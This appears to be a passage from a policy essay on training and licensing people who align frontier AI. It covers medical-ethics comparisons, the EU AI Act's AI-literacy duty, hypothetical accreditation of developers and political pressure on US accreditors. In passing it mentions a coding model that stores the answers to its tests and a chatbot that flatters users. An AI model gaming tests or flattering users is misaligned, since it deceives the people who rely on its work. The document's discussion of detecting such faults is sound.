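Licensing companies seems to suit frontier AI better than licensing individuals, because hundreds of people may work on one model and, as Mittelstadt himself notes, a fault can rarely be traced to a single person or decision. A regulator could require trained staff as a condition of the company's licence, as the American nuclear regulator does for power plants, and would have to inspect only a few companies. Individual licences would suit smaller systems better, because one engineer may choose the reward, test the model and approve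 its release.

Either kind of licence would need a new law and an agency with enough experts to enforce it. Company licensing could also protect the largest developers from competition, because they can most easily afford to comply.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt's proposal follows from a broader argument that AI cannot simply copy medical ethics. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many resembled the principles doctors use. He expected the AI principles to have less effect because AI development lacks four things that support ethics in medicine.

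Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders, and the people a system affects may not be its customers. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to more specific rules. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the ACM and IEEE codes are short and theoretical by comparison.

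Mittelstadt also argues that medicine has tested ways to turn principles into practice, including ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents from earlier cases. By contrast, a developer told only that a system must be "fair" has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. Finally, doctors are accountable because they can lose the right to practise if they are negligent, whereas the ACM can only expel a member, who can go on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes of conduct reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

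One reply is that American medicine also lacked much of this in 1900 and acquired it within a few decades. Mittelstadt would probably agree, since he recommends building some of the same institutions for AI.

His argument about methods is also weaker for alignment than for ethics in general. People can disagree for years about what makes a hiring system fair, but nobody wants a coding model that stores the answers to its tests. Researchers can measure this fault and several others, and examiners can grade a student's attempt to fix them. Experts still disagree about harder questions, such as how much evidence would show that an advanced model is safe.

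The interests of companies and the public also overlap more in alignment, because a company usually wants its model to do what the company intended. But they can still conflict. For example, if users keep paying for a chatbot that flatters them, the company may be slow to look for the fault.

Accountability has changed the most since 2019. Mittelstadt wrote then that no unified regulatory framework for AI existed, but the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. ABET has also written criteria for AI degrees. The Act and the criteria put obligations on organisations, but in most countries individual practitioners still have no licence that could be revoked. Mittelstadt might not see the lack of licensing as the main problem, because he thinks AI ethics concentrates too much on individuals and too little on the companies that employ them. On this view,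 even a well-designed alignment course would achieve little if employers could ignore what graduates had learned.

### Employers and research funders

Employers could act sooner than any legislature. A company could give every applicant for a machine learning job, with or without a degree, an hour to find a hidden fault in a small model. If enough companies did this, universities would have a reason to teach the skill. Computing teachers have said that weak demand from employers is one reason security remains optional at many universities.

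The federal government already sets educational standards for engineers it hires, and ABET accreditation is one way to meet them. Private companies have less reason to be strict. A developer competing for a few outstanding researchers is unlikely to reject one for lack of alignment training, and it would make more sense to provide the training after hiring. A hiring rule also wouldn't cover current staff, and the companies least interested in alignment would be the last to adopt one.

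Public research funders could reach doctoral students, whose degrees ABET's computing commission does not accredit. A funder could make it a condition of machine learning grants that everyone on the project has learned to test models for unintended behaviour. The US National Science Foundation set a precedent in 2010, when it began to require universities to train the students and postdoctoral researchers it supports in the responsible conduct of research.

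Most universities would probably comply quickly to protect their grants. But they could do so with a short online course unless the funder also checked what people had learned. Frontier developers pay for most of their own research, so the condition would affect them only when they hired people who had trained on public grants.

### The European duty to train staff

The AI Act includes a duty to train people already at work. Since February 2025, Article 4 has applied to organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge needed to make informed decisions about AI.

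According to Inside Privacy, the European Commission said in its guidance that it expected training to give staff a general understanding of AI and to reflect the organisation's role and the risks of its systems. The Commission did not prescribe a course, and organisations could keep internal records instead of issuing certificates.

The EU weakened the original duty before regulators could enforce it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reported that enforcement would start on 3 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the duty with measures to encourage training, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final compromise kept a weaker duty on companies. Digital Policy Alert records that the change entered into force on 27 July 2026.

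The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

The amended article is much weaker than the American rule for nuclear plants, which have to test each trainee on each task. A European company could probably comply with a short video and no test. The article also doesn't mention alignment, so even a developer that trains its own models could focus its staff training on privacy, bias and the correct use of chatbots.

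Legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Both problems arise because the article covers frontier developers as well as dentists with AI booking systems. A duty limited to companies that train the most capable models would not apply to dentists and could reasonably require much more, including practical tests.

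### Accredited training inside frontier developers

Frontier developers could also accept outside accreditation of their own training, much as American nuclear plants do through INPO. No frontier developer appears to have such a scheme for alignment. A hypothetical one might work like this:

1. The developer lists the jobs in which a mistake could let a misaligned model through, such as designing rewards, running evaluations and approving releases.
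2. It sets a practical test for each job. Someone who designs rewards, for example, might have to find a flaw that an examiner has planted in one.
3. An outside board watches some of these tests, interviews staff and reads reports of real faults that staff missed.
4. The board accredits the training, puts it on probation or refuses, and returns every few years.
5. Anyone who fails a test stays off that job until they pass.

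This would reach practitioners an American degree requirement misses, and it could begin within months. Staff would learn on the company's own models, so the training could change as quickly as the models did.

An AI board would lack INPO's federal backing, however, and its members would have less reason to cooperate. Nuclear plants could share their training methods without losing customers to one another. Frontier developers compete partly on how they train models, so they would be reluctant to show outsiders the faults they find and how they fix them. Confidentiality agreements could help, but the board would still need experts who did not depend on the companies for work.

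A voluntary board could do little to a developer that failed accreditation except publish the result. That might worry a company that sells to banks and governments. Failing would matter much more if those customers refused to buy from an unaccredited developer, or if a regulator could stop the company from releasing its next model.

### Box-ticking, capture and barriers to entry

People who must meet a requirement may do only what the inspector checks. Mittelstadt cites research in which professionals treated codes of ethics as checklists and followed their wording rather than their purpose. Alignment training could be treated the same way if a department only had to show a lecture title, or a company only had to show an attendance record.

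A practical examination is harder to fake and may not be very expensive. If marking took an hour per student, about 15 full-time examiners could mark the work of the roughly 26,600 people who graduate from accredited American computer science degrees each year. Designing new faults each year and supervising the examination would probably cost more than the marking. A cheaper multiple-choice test might also help, as the Series 66 examination seems to have.

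Industry capture is a more difficult problem. Professionals who set standards for their own field may use them to protect their interests, as happened in one Canadian dispute. Canadian Consulting Engineer reports that Newfoundland's engineering association objected to Memorial University offering a course called "software engineering" outside the engineering faculty. The association threatened to stop accrediting the university's engineering programme unless Memorial gave up the name and its trademark on it. The threat seems to have had nothing to do with how well Memorial taught engineering. The province's Supreme Court ruled that the association had to accredit the university's engineering programmes.

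Frontier AI developers could skew a syllabus they help write towards the faults they already know how to fix, or support requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. The US Education Department's new rules are meant to limit this kind of influence in other fields. AACOM's *AIM Rulemaking Reaches Consensus, Advancing Major Accreditation Changes* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed to separate accreditors of individual programmes from affiliated professional associations. The law firm Faegre Drinker described the effect as full separation.

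Complete separation would be hard for ABET, which is a federation of professional societies. But the rules may not apply to it, because they cover only accreditors that want federal recognition. Because the field has so few experts, a board that excluded everyone with ties to an AI company would lose many of the people who best understand current models. Publishing members' interests and giving outsiders a majority of the votes may be a better compromise.

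New requirements can also keep good people out, as they did when most Black medical schools closed. The ACM objected to testing programmers on fluid mechanics partly for this reason, since the test would have turned people away for not knowing something they did not need for their work. An alignment requirement would do less harm if anyone could take the examination without a particular degree, and if the requirement applied only to jobs where a mistake could be serious. Some exclusion is intended, because a person who cannot find an obvious flaw in a reward should not be the only one to check it.

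### Accreditors under political pressure

In October 2024 ABET approved a requirement that engineering degrees include awareness of diversity, equity and inclusion, starting with the 2025–26 reviews. It also opened a similar proposal for computing degrees to public comment (ABET, 2024). Four months later ABET had removed every reference to the subject from its criteria. *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards* (Moody, 2025) quotes an email in which ABET officials cited greater scrutiny of accreditors and recent American directives and legislation.

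President Trump increased the pressure that April with an executive order, Federal Register's *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (2025). The order accused accreditors of approving low-quality colleges while imposing "discriminatory ideology". It named the two main medical accreditors, LCME and ACGME, and directed the Education Secretary to consider suspending or ending their status as accreditors. LCME had required medical schools to recruit and retain students to achieve diversity suited to each school's mission, and ACGME had similar expectations of residency programmes.

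Both accreditors backed down within a month of the order. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that ACGME suspended enforcement of its diversity requirements on 9 May, 16 days after the order. Campus Reform, a conservative news site, reports in *Nation's largest medical residency accreditor closes DEI department, retires mandates* that ACGME later stopped enforcing them permanently and closed its diversity department. LCME dropped its requirement on 19 May.

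LCME, however, said it removed the requirement for every school because new laws in some states conflicted with it and LCME wanted the same expectations everywhere. A few states can therefore change what a national accreditor requires of schools in all the others. HealthDay (2026) reported that LCME later changed its curriculum standards too, and that those for 2027–28 no longer call for teaching students about health inequities.

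The federal rules of October 2026 make some of this pressure permanent. Spitalniak reports that accreditors will have to consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and cannot enforce diversity requirements that the administration defines as illegal. The Education Department answered more than 7,000 public comments in just over a month and changed little (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). A week after the rules appeared, Columbia University's accreditor announced a review of its standards (Cherukuri, 2026, *Columbia’s accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule*).

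People disagree about whether this is interference or a correction. Nicholas Kent, the department's senior official for higher education, told reporters that accreditors had acted as a "cartel" and that the rules would focus them on students' success. Critics quoted by Blake expect the administration to use accreditation to control universities. *The good, the bad, and the vague* (2026), by the free-speech organisation FIRE, finds that the rules protect campus speech better in some places and risk causing problems in others.

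Accreditors can drop a requirement much faster than they can establish one. ABET took years to make security compulsory, but it dropped its diversity requirement for engineers before the first review. A future government could treat an alignment requirement the same way. The executive order also tells the Education Department to stop accreditors from causing "credential inflation" that burdens students with unnecessary costs, and opponents could use that phrase against any new compulsory course.

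A government could use the same powers to promote the teaching of alignment in universities, but its successor could reverse the decision. The wording of a requirement might make reversal less likely. Departments may teach "responsible AI" largely through examples of racial or sexual bias, which are close to the subjects accreditors have just removed. A requirement to test models for unintended behaviour is more technical, and both parties would probably find it easier to accept.
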